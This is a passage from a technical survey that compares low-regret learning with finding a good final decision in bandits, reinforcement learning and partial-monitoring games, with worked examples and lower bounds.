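The averaging identity gives one direction. The other direction converts a learner that makes good final decisions into one with low regret. In block t, the new learner takes one exploration step and then plays the currently recommended arm for t rounds. After n rounds it has taken about √(2n) exploration steps, so its average regret goes to zero if the suboptimality of the recommended arms does. The construction is a repeated form of explore-then-commit.

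Bubeck and colleagues then use final suboptimality, which is easier to analyse, to determine when low regret is possible. If the arms form a metric space and the mean reward can be any continuous function, sublinear regret is possible exactly when the space is separable, meaning that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do on the real line. In a separable space, a learner can draw arms at random from a distribution that gives every region some probability, return to them repeatedly and recommend the best one so far. A non-separable space contains uncountably many non-overlapping regions, and the mean reward may be positive in only one of them. A learner gives positive probability to at most countably many of these regions, so it misses most of them.

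The equivalence covers whether each goal is achievable but not how quickly. No single rate holds for all continuous functions on a space with infinitely many arms, because the region of high reward can be arbitrarily small.

Rates are possible when the rewards have more structure, as in a logistic bandit, where each arm has d known features and gives a reward of 1 with a probability that is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of them. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) gives an algorithm whose final suboptimality is of order d/√(Tκ), up to logarithms and smaller terms, and proves that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. Here κ is larger when the curve is flatter at the best arm. As with K arms, the worst-case rate is the best known regret rate divided by T.

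The two goals can still diverge sharply in some logistic bandits within a moderate number of rounds. Some of these bandits have low-reward arms that reveal a lot about the other arms. Methods designed for the final decision keep sampling these arms and find a good arm much faster, while low-regret methods avoid them because each pull adds a lot of regret.

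## Does reinforcement learning need different exploration for each goal?

On the hardest problems, the same exploration works for both goals. An optimistic learner built for low regret also finds a near-optimal policy at the best possible rate, provided it has a good stopping rule. On easier problems, the two goals can require very different exploration, because a learner must reach a state before it can learn anything there, and the policies that earn the most reward may rarely reach it.

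In an episodic problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the total reward per episode is at most H. T is the number of episodes.

Undirected exploration can fail badly in reinforcement learning, whether the goal is low regret or a good final policy. In a K-armed bandit, a learner that spreads its pulls evenly finds a good arm at a nearly optimal rate. Jamieson uses a combination lock to show how the same approach fails in reinforcement learning. The lock has one live state for each step and one dead state. In each live state, one action leads to the next live state, and every other action leads to the dead state, where the learner stays until the episode ends. The only reward is 1 for the correct action in the last live state. With A actions and H steps, a learner that picks actions at random collects this reward with probability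 1/Aᴴ, which for 2 actions and 20 steps is about one episode in a million. An optimistic learner needs far fewer episodes because it keeps returning to live states with untested actions.

### Optimism is enough in the worst case

Azar and colleagues introduced UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration) in 2017. Much like UBEV, it plans each episode by working backwards and adding a margin to every estimate. Its best version derives the margins from Bernstein's inequality, which makes them narrow where the value of the next state varies little.

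The best possible rates depend on whether the dynamics, meaning the rewards and transition probabilities, can differ from step to step. If they can, Kaufmann gives UCBVI's regret as √(SAH³T), and no learner has a better worst-case rate. For the final policy, Domingues and colleagues proved in 2021 that every (ε, δ)-PAC learner needs on the order of

(SAH³/ε²) log(1/δ)

episodes on some problem. If the dynamics are the same in every step, the learner can pool its data across steps, and the best rate drops to (SAH²/ε²) log(1/δ). With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, which is a tenth of the largest possible reward, the two formulas give about 30,000 and 6,000 episodes before constants.

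Converting UCBVI's regret bound gives a sample complexity of order SAH³/(ε²δ²), which matches the lower bound in S, A, H and ε but not in δ. In the example, the converted bound is 4 million episodes instead of 30,000.

BPI-UCRL (BPI stands for best policy identification) avoids this loss. It chooses its policies as UCBVI does, with simpler margins, and uses Kaufmann's stopping rule, which waits until the upper and lower limits on the best value are within ε of each other. It then outputs the policy that looks best by the lower limits. That policy's true value is at least its lower limit, which is within ε of the upper limit, and the upper limit is at least the optimal value. The output is therefore ε-optimal whenever the learner stops, as long as all the limits hold. They hold in every episode at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and δ affects only the width of the margins, through log(1/δ).

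The limits also close quickly. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* bounds the distance between them by three times the sum of the margins that the next policy expects to meet on its way through the episode. A learner that has not stopped therefore expects to meet margins worth at least ε/3 in its next episode. The margin after n visits is about H√(β/n), where β is of order log(1/δ) for small δ. Over τ episodes, the margins met at any one step add up to at most 2H√(SAβτ), so those met at all H steps add up to at most 2H²√(SAβτ). If this sum is at least τε/3, then

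τ ≤ 36 SAH⁴β/ε².

This sketch ignores the difference between expected and actual visits. The resulting bound is a factor of H above the lower bound. Ménard and colleagues removed that factor in 2021 with Bernstein margins and a more elaborate stopping rule. A learner can therefore explore optimistically for either goal, and only the stopping rule and the output need to change.

### A state worth visiting on purpose

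Wagenmaker and colleagues give a three-state problem where this agreement fails. Every episode begins in a start state. One action, the main road, gives a reward of 1 and leads to a common state with probability 1 − p and to a rare state with probability p. Another action, the detour, gives no reward and always leads to the rare state. The common and rare states each have one action with mean reward 0.5 + Δ and another with mean reward 0.5, and the episode ends after either action.

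The detour lowers expected reward by exactly 1, so a low-regret learner must nearly always take the main road. It then sees the rare state in only about pT of T episodes. Finding the better action in a state takes about 1/Δ² visits, ignoring constants and a log(1/δ) factor, so this learner needs about 1/(pΔ²) episodes to find the better action in the rare state. A learner that always takes the detour needs about 1/Δ². With p = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, the low-regret learner needs about 10,000 episodes and the other needs about 100. Learning the common state adds about 100 episodes in either case.

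The factor of 1/p assumes that the low-regret learner almost never takes the detour. A regret bound of √T alone would allow up to √T detours in T episodes, which would help a lot at this scale. The advantage of going there on purpose approaches 1/p only when the gap is small:

| Gap Δ | Visits needed | Episodes, main road only | Episodes, with √T detours | Episodes, detour every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
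| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 3,800 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 905,000 | 10,000 |

A better output rule cannot close this gap, because the proof holds however the low-regret learner processes its data. The learner lacks data from the rare state. Optimistic learners with PAC guarantees, such as BPI-UCRL, have the same weakness because they gather data in the same way. Methods that try only actions that might still be optimal also have this weakness, since the detour is clearly a bad way to earn reward.

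The example concerns a learner that must find the exactly optimal policy. A wrong action in the rare state loses Δ in one episode out of 100, or 0.001 on average, so a learner that only needs ε = 0.01 can ignore that state. Wagenmaker and colleagues give another example in which the required accuracy matters directly. It has S states and two steps, and the best first action provides little information about the states that follow. For small enough ε, any low-regret learner needs at least on the order of S log(1/δ)/ε episodes. Their algorithm finds the optimal policy in a number of episodes that is polynomial in S and stops growing once ε is below 1/3. When ε is exponentially small in S, low-regret learners therefore need exponentially more episodes than their algorithm.

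### What it costs to reach a state

To measure the difficulty of a problem like this, Wagenmaker and colleagues combine two costs: the number of visits that a state requires and the number of episodes that each visit requires. Let w(s) be the probability that an exploration policy reaches state s at step h, and let Δ(s, a) be the loss from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. If every state has a single best action, the gap-visitation complexity for finding the optimal policy is

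C* = Σₕ min over exploration policies of maxₛ (1/w(s)) Σₐ 1/Δ(s, a)²,

where the inner sum runs over the inferior actions. That inner sum is the bandit hardness measure for the state, and dividing by w(s) converts visits into episodes. Jamieson derives the formula by working backwards. In the last step, each state is an ordinary best-arm problem. Once the learner knows how to act from step h + 1 onwards, it can try an action at step h, follow the known policy to the end and treat the total reward as a single pull of an arm.

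In the three-state example with p = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, an exploration policy that takes each road about half the time reaches the common and the rare state with probability 1/2 each. The last step then contributes 100/0.5 = 200, and the start state contributes 1 because the detour's gap is 1. The total is 201, compared with 100/0.01 = 10,000 for a learner confined to the main road.

MOCA (Monte Carlo action elimination) achieves this complexity up to logarithms, factors of H and lower-order terms. It too works backwards. At each step it travels to the states it has not yet resolved, tries the remaining actions, follows its chosen policy for the rest of the episode and drops actions whose average total reward is too low. To reach those states, MOCA replaces the real rewards with artificial ones, giving a reward of 1 for reaching a state and action it still needs and 0 for everything else. It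 then runs a low-regret algorithm on the artificial rewards, so it uses low-regret learning to navigate rather than to earn the real reward.

For a target accuracy ε, MOCA can learn hard-to-reach states less precisely. If no policy can reach a state with probability above W, a mistake of size ε/W there lowers the policy's value by at most ε. Ruling out larger mistakes takes about AW²/ε² visits, and each visit takes about 1/W episodes, so the total is about AW/ε² episodes. A state that the learner can reach at most 1 percent of the time therefore needs about a hundredth as many episodes as one it can always reach. The full complexity also includes a term of H²/ε² for each combination of state, action and step that is too close to optimal for MOCA to rule out.

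This scheme wastes exploration on the rare state. The detour can reach that state with certainty, so W = 1 and MOCA explores it thoroughly, although the best policy goes there only 1 percent of the time. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge this waste and suggest weighting states by how often near-optimal policies visit them. In the worst case, MOCA's bound is a factor of H² above the best possible rate. The number of visits MOCA tries to collect also includes a factor of 2¹⁸, or 262,144, so the version that the proof covers would need far more than 10,000 episodes on the three-state example.

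### When transitions are not random

Optimistic exploration has an instance-dependent bound too. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* proves that BPI-UCRL needs at most about

Σ H⁴ log(1/δ) / (p_min · max(gap, ε)²)

episodes, ignoring a further term that grows with S. The sum runs over all combinations of state, action and step, and p_min is the smallest positive probability with which any deterministic policy reaches the combination. For the rare state p_min is 0.01, so the bound contains the same 10,000 as before, multiplied by H⁴.

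Each policy that can reach the combination has a maximum shortfall from optimal value across the states it can reach. The gap in this formula is the smallest of these maximum shortfalls, and it is never smaller than the gap in MOCA's bound. MOCA's bound is better on problems where good policies rarely reach an important state, and BPI-UCRL's is better where a policy's mistakes are each small but add up.

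If transitions are deterministic, a deterministic policy either always reaches a given state or never does, so p_min is 1 and the penalty for optimism disappears. A version of BPI-UCRL that assumes deterministic transitions is within a factor of H³ of the best possible instance-dependent rate. The large separations thus come from randomness in the transitions, which can make the most rewarding route to a state unreliable.

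### Why a regret bound for one problem does not convert

Instance-dependent regret bounds for reinforcement learning resemble those for bandits. In Jamieson's proof, an action with gap Δ stops contributing to regret once its margin falls below Δ/(4H), which takes about H⁴ log T/Δ² visits. The margins over those visits add up to about H³ log T/Δ. Regret is therefore at most of order

Σ H³ log T/Δ

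over all combinations with a positive gap, plus terms for the optimal actions.

Dividing by T suggests that the learner needs about H³/(Δε) episodes for each combination, which is much less than the worst-case rate when the gaps are large compared with ε. Wagenmaker and colleagues left open whether a PAC learner can achieve a bound of this form with a factor of only log(1/δ), and *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* proves that in general it cannot.

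The proof uses a problem in which low regret is very easy to achieve but certification is very hard. The states form a binary tree, plus one final state. The learner walks down from the root, and each state at the bottom has A actions. All of these actions leave the learner in place until the second-last step, when they all lead to the final state. There, one of two actions has mean reward ε. All other rewards have mean 0, and all rewards have normal noise with variance 1.

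Every route is equally good for regret, so the learner can lose reward only by picking the wrong action in the final state. The problem is effectively a two-armed bandit with gap ε. A variant of UCBVI has regret of at most (8/ε) log(2SAHT²) + 2ε. Its average regret falls to εδ, the point where a conversion would stop, after on the order of log(SAH)/(ε²δ) episodes, up to a further logarithm in 1/(ε²δ).

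A PAC learner doesn't know that the other rewards are 0. If one of the actions at the bottom of the tree secretly paid slightly more than ε, every policy that missed it would be more than ε below the best. The learner must try each of these actions often enough to rule this out, which takes about log(1/δ)/ε² visits apiece. There are at least S/4 such states with A actions each, and one episode tests only one action at the second-last step. Every (ε, δ)-PAC learner therefore needs at least

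SA log(1/(4δ)) / (16ε²)

episodes on this problem.

The conversion still works in the sense that, after the smaller number of episodes, a policy drawn at random from the run is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. But that number depends on the unknown problem, so the experimenter cannot tell when it is safe to stop. A minimax regret bound avoids this difficulty because it gives a single T, known in advance, that is enough for every problem in the class. The result also explains why MOCA needs extra episodes for near-optimal actions, since no algorithm can avoid them in the worst case.

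The episode count for regret grows with log(SA) and the PAC lower bound grows with SA, so the difference is exponential in form. Because of the constants, though, the PAC lower bound is larger only when there are many state-action pairs. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and H = 20, the two bounds are equal at about 300,000 pairs, where both are about 3 million episodes. With ten times as many pairs, the PAC lower bound is 9 times the count for regret.

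### A conflict without navigation

The two goals conflict even in a contextual bandit, which is reinforcement learning with a single step. The learner sees a context, such as a customer's profile, and picks an action, which has no effect on the next context because contexts arrive at random. *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Li, Ratliff and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm with the best worst-case regret can also have the best PAC sample complexity on every problem.

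The example has m equally likely contexts, two actions, 0 and 1, and m candidate policies. Policy i plays action 1 in context i and action 0 in every other context. Policy 1 is the best, because its action has mean reward Δ in every context and the other action has mean reward 0. Rewards have normal noise with variance 1. Every other policy i differs from policy 1 only in contexts 1 and i, so its expected reward is 2Δ/m lower.

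To be sure that policy 1 is the best, the learner has to rule out every rival. If action 1 paid slightly more than 2Δ in context i, policy i would be better. Ruling this out takes about log(1/δ)/(2Δ²) trials of action 1 in context i, and each trial costs Δ in regret. Over all the contexts, the necessary trials cost about m log(1/δ)/(2Δ). A learner with the best worst-case regret may lose only about √(T log m) in T rounds, so it must spread these trials over a run of order

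m²/(Δ² log m)

rounds, ignoring the dependence on δ. A learner that ignores regret can play both actions equally often. Each context then gets T/(2m) trials of action 1, and about (m/Δ²) log m rounds are enough. With m = 1,000 and Δ = 1, the counts are about 145,000 and 6,900, before constants.

As in the three-state example, the learner must identify the exact best policy, even though the runner-up is only 0.002 worse. At that accuracy, the worst-case PAC bound is also of order m², up to logarithms, so the low-regret learner gets almost no benefit from this problem being easier than the worst case.

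The efficient algorithm of Li and colleagues assumes a large set of past contexts, without rewards, from which it estimates how common each kind of context is. A website with years of visitor records has such data, but a new clinical trial may not. Li and colleagues also find that learning the final policy can take fewer rounds than running a separate experiment in each context. With C contexts, separate best-arm experiments take about (CA/ε²) log(1/δ) rounds. Comparing whole policies takes about (A/ε²)(C + log(1/δ)), up to logarithms, because a policy's value is an average over contexts, so mistakes in a few of them have little effect.

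### Exploring before anyone sets the reward

An experimenter may collect data before deciding what to optimise, as when a robotics team wants one dataset for many tasks. Chi Jin and colleagues formalised this in 2020 as reward-free exploration. The learner first explores without seeing rewards. After it stops, it may be given any reward function and must output a policy for it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policies for all reward functions must be ε-optimal simultaneously.

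Regret is undefined while the learner explores, because without a reward no policy is better than another. Even so, the RF-UCRL algorithm presented by Kaufmann is essentially UCBVI with the reward removed. It keeps an upper limit on the error in its estimate of any policy's value under any reward function, and it plays the policy for which this limit is largest. It stops once the limit at the start state is at most ε/2. Given a reward function, it then outputs the policy that is best in its estimated model. The estimated values of this policy and the truly best policy are both within ε/2 of their true values. The output policy's estimated value is at least as high as the best policy's, so its true value is at most ε below the best.

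The best version of this approach needs about

(SAH³/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)

episodes. The added S is there because a known reward requires the learner to estimate the average of one value function over the next states, while an unknown reward requires the whole distribution over S next states. In the earlier example with 10 states, the cost rises from about 30,000 to 130,000 episodes, so reward-free exploration pays off, before constants, if the team has at least five reward functions in mind. With 1,000 states and the same δ, the cost rises by a factor of more than 300. Steier describes the extra cost as an upfront investment in data that the experimenter can reuse for later tasks.

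#### Covering the states efficiently

Reward-free exploration and MOCA both have to visit each combination of state, action and step a required number of times, in as few episodes as possible. An exploration policy can be scored by dividing each combination's required number of visits by the probability that the policy reaches it, and taking the largest result. Al Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann proved in 2023 that the expected number of episodes is at least 1 − δ times the lowest score over all exploration policies.

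Their algorithm CovGame comes close to this bound by treating the task as a game in which one player puts weight on the combinations that still lack visits, and UCBVI then chooses actions using these weights as rewards. An exploration method built on CovGame visits each state in proportion to how easily the learner can reach it. On some problems, this method replaces the S in the main reward-free term with Sᵅ for some α below 1, so even a guarantee for every possible reward function can need fewer samples than in the worst case.

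For a known reward, PEDEL and PRINCIPLE are newer alternatives to MOCA that evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. They use few samples on states that only bad policies visit, but they may have to estimate the good policies to accuracy ε. On the three-state example with ε = 0.01, MOCA's complexity is still about 200, while PEDEL's is at least 10,000, ignoring factors of H. PEDEL would do better if a bad first action led to many states with small gaps.

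Steier calls instance-dependent identification with function approximation almost entirely unexplored, although Wagenmaker and Jamieson designed PEDEL in 2022 for problems with linear structure. For problems with finitely many states, Kaufmann judged in June 2025 that the instance-dependent complexity of finding the best policy remained hard to characterise and that the available algorithms were complex.

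## Can a good final decision be much cheaper to find than low regret?

In K-armed bandits and in reinforcement learning with finitely many states, the best worst-case regret divided by T matches the best worst-case final suboptimality, up to logarithmic factors. The problem below is an exception. Its best possible final suboptimality is of order 1/√T, but its best possible regret is of order T^(2/3), so converting a regret bound guarantees a final suboptimality of order T^(−1/3) at best.

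### A decision that pays nothing and reveals the best arm

The problem adapts an example that Foster, Golowich and Han use to compare regret bounds. There are more than T² ordinary arms. Each gives a reward of exactly 1/2 on every pull, except one good arm, which gives 1/2 + α for some α between 0 and 1/2. A further decision, the reveal, gives a reward of 0. With probability α² it shows the learner which arm is good, and otherwise nothing. The learner knows this setup but not α or which arm is good.

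Rewards have no noise, so a single pull of the good arm identifies it. But with more than T² arms, T blind pulls hit the good arm with probability below 1/T, so revealing is the only practical source of information. Each reveal loses 1/2 + α. In the original example, the chance of a signal is about 1/√T regardless of the gap, and regret of order √T is possible, up to logarithms. Tying this chance to α² makes small gaps harder to resolve, as in an ordinary bandit.

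**Final decision.** A learner that cares only about its output reveals in every round. It outputs the arm it was shown, or any ordinary arm if it never got a signal. The second case has probability (1 − α²)ᵀ and loses α, so the expected final suboptimality is at most

αe^(−α²T).

This is largest at α = 1/√(2T), where it equals 1/√(2eT). No learner can do noticeably better, because none can reveal more than T times.

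A learner can get low regret by revealing for at most N = T^(2/3) rounds, stopping as soon as it gets a signal, and then committing to the arm it was shown, or to any ordinary arm if it got no signal. Each reveal adds at most 1 to the regret, so together they add at most T^(2/3). Committing to a wrong arm adds at most αTe^(−α²N) in expectation, which by the same calculation never exceeds T/√(2eN) = 0.43 · T^(2/3). The total regret is at most 1.43 · T^(2/3).

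### Why no learner has lower regret

Let α = T^(−1/3), and suppose the learner even knows this value. A reveal succeeds with probability T^(−2/3), and a learner that plays wrong arms for the whole run loses αT = T^(2/3).

As long as no signal arrives and every arm pays 1/2, the learner gets no useful feedback. Once we fix its random choices in advance, it follows a fixed plan of T decisions. Let m be the number of reveals in that plan, and let q = (1 − α²)ᵐ be the probability that all of them fail. The learner stops following the plan at the first success, so the expected number of planned reveals that it carries out is

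(1 − q)/α² = (1 − q) · T^(2/3),

and each loses at least 1/2. With probability q there is no signal, and the learner also loses α in every ordinary round. If m is at most T/2, there are at least T/2 such rounds, and together they lose at least T^(2/3)/2. The expected regret is then at least

(1 − q) · T^(2/3)/2 + q · T^(2/3)/2 = T^(2/3)/2.

If m is larger than T/2, q is so small (below 10⁻²¹ for a million rounds) that the first term alone gives practically the same bound. The learner might also hit the good arm by luck, but this has probability below 1/T and saves at most T, so it lowers the bound by less than 1.

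### One million rounds

For T = 1,000,000, the lower bound on worst-case regret is 5,000. The low-regret learner reveals at most 10,000 times and has expected regret of at most about 8,400, so the best possible worst-case regret is between 5,000 and about 8,400.

| α | Regret with at most 10,000 reveals | Final suboptimality of that learner | Final suboptimality after revealing in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
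| 0.0007 | 5,700 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| 0.006 | 8,400 | 0.0042 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.01 | 6,900 | 0.0037 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.1 | 60 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | practically 0 |

The third column assumes that the low-regret learner outputs the arm it was shown. The standard conversion by random draw guarantees only the average regret, which is 0.0084 in the worst case. The learner that reveals in every round has a final suboptimality of at most 0.0004, but its cumulative regret is above 500,000.

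Part of the difference comes from the random draw. At α = 0.006, the low-regret learner spends about 0.8 percent of its rounds revealing, and drawing one of those rounds outputs a decision with zero reward. Outputting the arm it was shown instead halves the loss. The rest comes from missing data, which no output rule can fix. Suppose a learner's expected regret is at most B for every α. When α is tiny, signals almost never arrive, so the learner can make only about 2B reveals on average without breaking this bound. It cannot tell a tiny α from a slightly larger one until it gets a signal, so when α = 1/√(4B) it also makes at most about 2B reveals on average before the first signal. Its final suboptimality at this α is at least about 0.3/√B. With B = 8,400 this is 0.0033, nearly eight times the other learner's 0.0004.

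The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy differs even more. To guarantee ε = 0.01 for every α, revealing in every round takes 1/(2eε²), or about 1,840 rounds. Converting the low-regret learner's regret into the same guarantee takes about 600,000 rounds, because the number of rounds then grows like 1/ε³.

Explore-then-commit converts a method for finding a good final decision into a learner with regret of order T^(2/3), and no learner achieves a better rate in this problem. This conversion also limits how far apart the two criteria can be. If final suboptimality falls like 1/√T, the best average regret is at most of order T^(−1/3), so the ratio of average regret to final suboptimality cannot grow faster than T^(1/6), which is 10 for a million rounds.

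### What makes information expensive

In a K-armed bandit, detecting a small gap Δ takes about 1/Δ² pulls, each with regret of only Δ, so the total regret is about 1/Δ. In the revealing problem, finding the good arm similarly takes about 1/α² reveals, but each has regret of at least 1/2 however small α is, so the total is about 1/α². The learner must either incur this regret or accept regret of α in every round.

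Occasional perfect signals are not essential. In another class of problems that Foster, Golowich and Han study, a reveal shows the learner one coin flip for every arm. The coins are fair except the good arm's, which comes up heads with probability 1/2 + α. With α of order T^(−1/3), the best regret is again of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms. With a trillion arms and α = 0.01, a million reveals would put the good arm's expected fraction of heads 20 standard deviations above 1/2, which is enough to pick it out.

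Some reinforcement learning problems have a similar structure. Many algorithms for finding a good policy explore by following a promising policy up to some step and then acting at random, which can lose a lot of reward. In *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, Chen, Mei and Bai (2022) choose the exploration policy and the output policy separately. For a broad family of problems, they need on the order of 1/ε² episodes, while the earlier general method, which finds a good policy by achieving low regret, needed 1/ε³. The difference disappears when the policies that are optimal under some candidate model also gather the necessary data, because they then obtain regret of order √T. Since they compare only upper bounds, their result does not prove that low regret is harder in these problems, whereas the argument above does prove this for the revealing problem.

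### Games in which the learner never sees its loss

The revealing problem needs a huge number of arms, but a game with three actions can have the same separation. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives a simple version of spam filtering. The learner marks each message as "spam" or "not spam", loses 1 if it is wrong, and never sees the correct label. It can also answer "don't know", in which case it loses c and learns the correct label.

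Suppose that 51 percent of messages are legitimate. Marking everything "not spam" loses 0.49 per message, and marking everything "spam" loses 0.51. Detecting this difference takes thousands of "don't know" answers, each of which loses c. If c = 0.6, each one loses 0.11 more than the best guess, and this extra loss stays above 0.1 even as the two kinds of message become equally common. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the best possible regret as order T^(2/3) for c above 1/2. If c = 0.5, the extra loss is only 0.01, and it shrinks along with the difference between the two guesses. For 0 < c ≤ 1/2, the best regret is of order √T, up to logarithms. For c = 0, the learner can always answer "don't know" and has no regret.

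Now suppose that the messages are independent random draws and c = 0.6. By a normal approximation, a learner that answers "don't know" N times and then outputs the more common label has an expected final suboptimality of at most 0.17/√N. After a million rounds, this bound is 0.00017. To minimize worst-case regret over the same million rounds, a learner should stop answering "don't know" after about 9,000 messages, which gives a worst-case regret of about 2,700. Its average regret per round is 0.0027, or 16 times the first learner's bound.

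### The four classes of partial monitoring

The spam game is an instance of partial monitoring, which *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) describes as a bandit with loss and observation decoupled. A finite game consists of two tables that the learner knows. For each combination of action and outcome, one table gives the loss and the other gives the feedback symbol the learner sees. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2015) lists ordinary bandits and dynamic pricing as examples. In dynamic pricing, a seller sees whether a customer buys at the posted price but not how much the customer would have paid.

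Bartók and co-authors proved in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) that, apart from certain degenerate games, the best possible regret in a game with two outcomes is 0 or of order √T, T^(2/3) or T, up to logarithmic factors. They called these four classes trivial, easy, hard and hopeless, respectively. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved in 2001 that every game is either hopeless or has regret of at most order T^(3/4), and Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors improved this bound to T^(2/3) in 2006. Later work extended the four classes to any finite number of outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for games in which an adversary picks the outcomes, including degenerate games. The spam game with c = 0.5 is degenerate because "don't know" is never the only best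 action but still provides useful information.

A game's class depends on what the learner can estimate. Two actions are neighbours if each is best for some mixtures of outcomes and the two sets of mixtures share a boundary. A game is globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours from the feedback of all actions together. It is locally observable if, for each pair of neighbours, the learner can estimate this difference using only feedback from those two actions and any others that are also best along their shared boundary. In a locally observable game, the learner can therefore settle a close comparison by playing nearly optimal actions. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes the distinction in terms of the loss incurred to get information, which is small in locally observable games and heavy in games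 that are only globally observable.

| Class | Condition | Best regret | Best final suboptimality, random outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable, with neighbours | √T | 1/√T |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 1/√T |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | does not shrink |

These rates ignore logarithms. Most work on partial monitoring concerns regret, but the last column follows from the definitions if the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In a globally observable game with K actions, for any two actions there is a function v of the action played and its feedback whose sum over all K actions equals the difference in loss between the two, whatever the outcome. If the learner picks actions uniformly at random, K times v is an unbiased estimate of that difference. Let V be the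 largest absolute value of these functions. Hoeffding's inequality implies that after T rounds all the estimates are accurate to within order KV√(log K/T). The learner outputs the action with the lowest estimated loss relative to a fixed reference action, so its final suboptimality is also of this order, in both easy and hard games.

No learner can guarantee a final suboptimality that shrinks faster than 1/√T in a game with neighbouring actions. Shifting the outcome distribution by about 1/√T can change which of two neighbours is better, and T rounds are too few to detect the shift reliably. In a hopeless game, the final suboptimality cannot go to zero, because explore-then-commit would then give sublinear regret, which is impossible in such a game.

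The classification describes only how regret grows with T. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that the constant in the bounds then available for easy games could be arbitrarily large, even for fixed numbers of actions and outcomes. An easy game can therefore have worse guarantees than a hard one for any realistic T. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the four classes to linear games with finitely many actions, but leaves open how to classify games with continuous actions.

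### Paying for labels

In label-efficient prediction, the learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds and can ask to see the losses of all K actions in at most n rounds. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives a lower bound on regret of order T√(log K/n), building on a 2005 proof by Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors. If each request shows the loss of only one action, the order is T√(K/n). With 10 actions and 10,000 requests over a million rounds, the two bounds are about 15,000 and 32,000, ignoring constants.

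If the only restriction is a limit of n labels, average regret is of order √(log K/n), which is also the accuracy of the best final decision that n labels allow when the losses are random draws. The two goals differ when each label adds 1 to the learner's loss, because a learner that wants low regret must then balance n against T√(log K/n). With the same K and T, the total is smallest at n of about 8,300, where it is about 25,000, or 0.025 per round. A learner that cares only about its final decision asks for a label in every round and reaches about √(log K/T) = 0.0015.

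Queries can also reduce regret. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), a query shows the learner the best action for the current round before it acts, so it loses nothing in that round. With n queries, T rounds and K actions, regret is at most the smaller of 2T√(2 log K/n) and 2T² log K/n². For 100,000 queries in a million rounds with K = 10, the first bound is about 13,600 and the second about 460.

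### Final decisions with hidden rewards in general

Partial monitoring usually assumes finitely many actions and outcomes. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) studies the final decision in a much more general setting. The decision set and model class can be arbitrary, and the learner receives observations but never sees its reward. Each model specifies the mean reward of every decision, so the learner can identify good decisions only by working out which model is true.

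They prove upper and lower bounds on final suboptimality, but the two can differ by as much as a square, and part of this difference is unavoidable. They construct two classes of two-player games that have identical mean rewards and in which every pair of models is equally easy to tell apart from data. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Finding one takes about 1/ε rounds in one class and 1/ε² in the other, up to logarithms, or roughly 100 rounds versus 10,000 for ε = 0.01. Any formula that uses only mean rewards and pairwise distances between models gives the same answer for both classes, so it cannot be right for both. The result carries over to hidden rewards because they also prove that finding equilibria and learning with hidden rewards are essentially equivalent problems.

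## What determines the best possible regret and final risk in a general problem?

Each rate so far has come from its own argument, such as confidence intervals for bandits, visit counts for reinforcement learning and observability for partial monitoring. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), a number computed from the model class, yields many of these rates by a single argument. Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced it for regret in 2021, and Foster, Golowich and Han sharpened it and extended it to final suboptimality in 2023. For each criterion, the DEC gives a lower bound, and a general algorithm comes close to it. The remaining gap reflects the difficulty of estimating the model, and later work has only partly closed it.

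### How quickly data separate two models

A learner can rule out a model only if its data would look different under that model. The DEC measures this difference by the squared Hellinger distance. For distributions P and Q over finitely many outcomes x, it is

D²(P, Q) = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. For coins that land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.0101, and for coins with probability 0.5 and 0.5 + Δ it is about Δ² when Δ is small.

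Over n independent flips, the squared distance grows to 2 − 2(1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is close to nD² when nD² is small. For the two coins above, it is 0.80 after 100 flips. A learner therefore needs about 1/D² rounds to begin to tell two models apart. After T rounds, it cannot reliably distinguish two models whose squared distance, averaged over the decisions it played, is well below 1/T.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner sees them, the mean rewards of a decision under two models differ by at most D. Two models that the data cannot separate must therefore have nearly the same mean rewards for the decisions the learner played, but they may have completely different mean rewards for the others.

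### A game between the learner and an opponent

The DEC is the value of a game played around a reference model M̄, which stands for the learner's current estimate. In the version for final decisions, the learner chooses a distribution q for exploring and a distribution p for its output. An opponent then picks a model M from the class. The opponent can only pick a model that is hard to distinguish from M̄ under q, meaning that the average squared distance is at most ε². The value of the game is

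min over p, q of max over M of E[f_M(π_M) − f_M(π)], with π drawn from p,

subject to E[D²(M(π), M̄(π))] ≤ ε², with π drawn from q.

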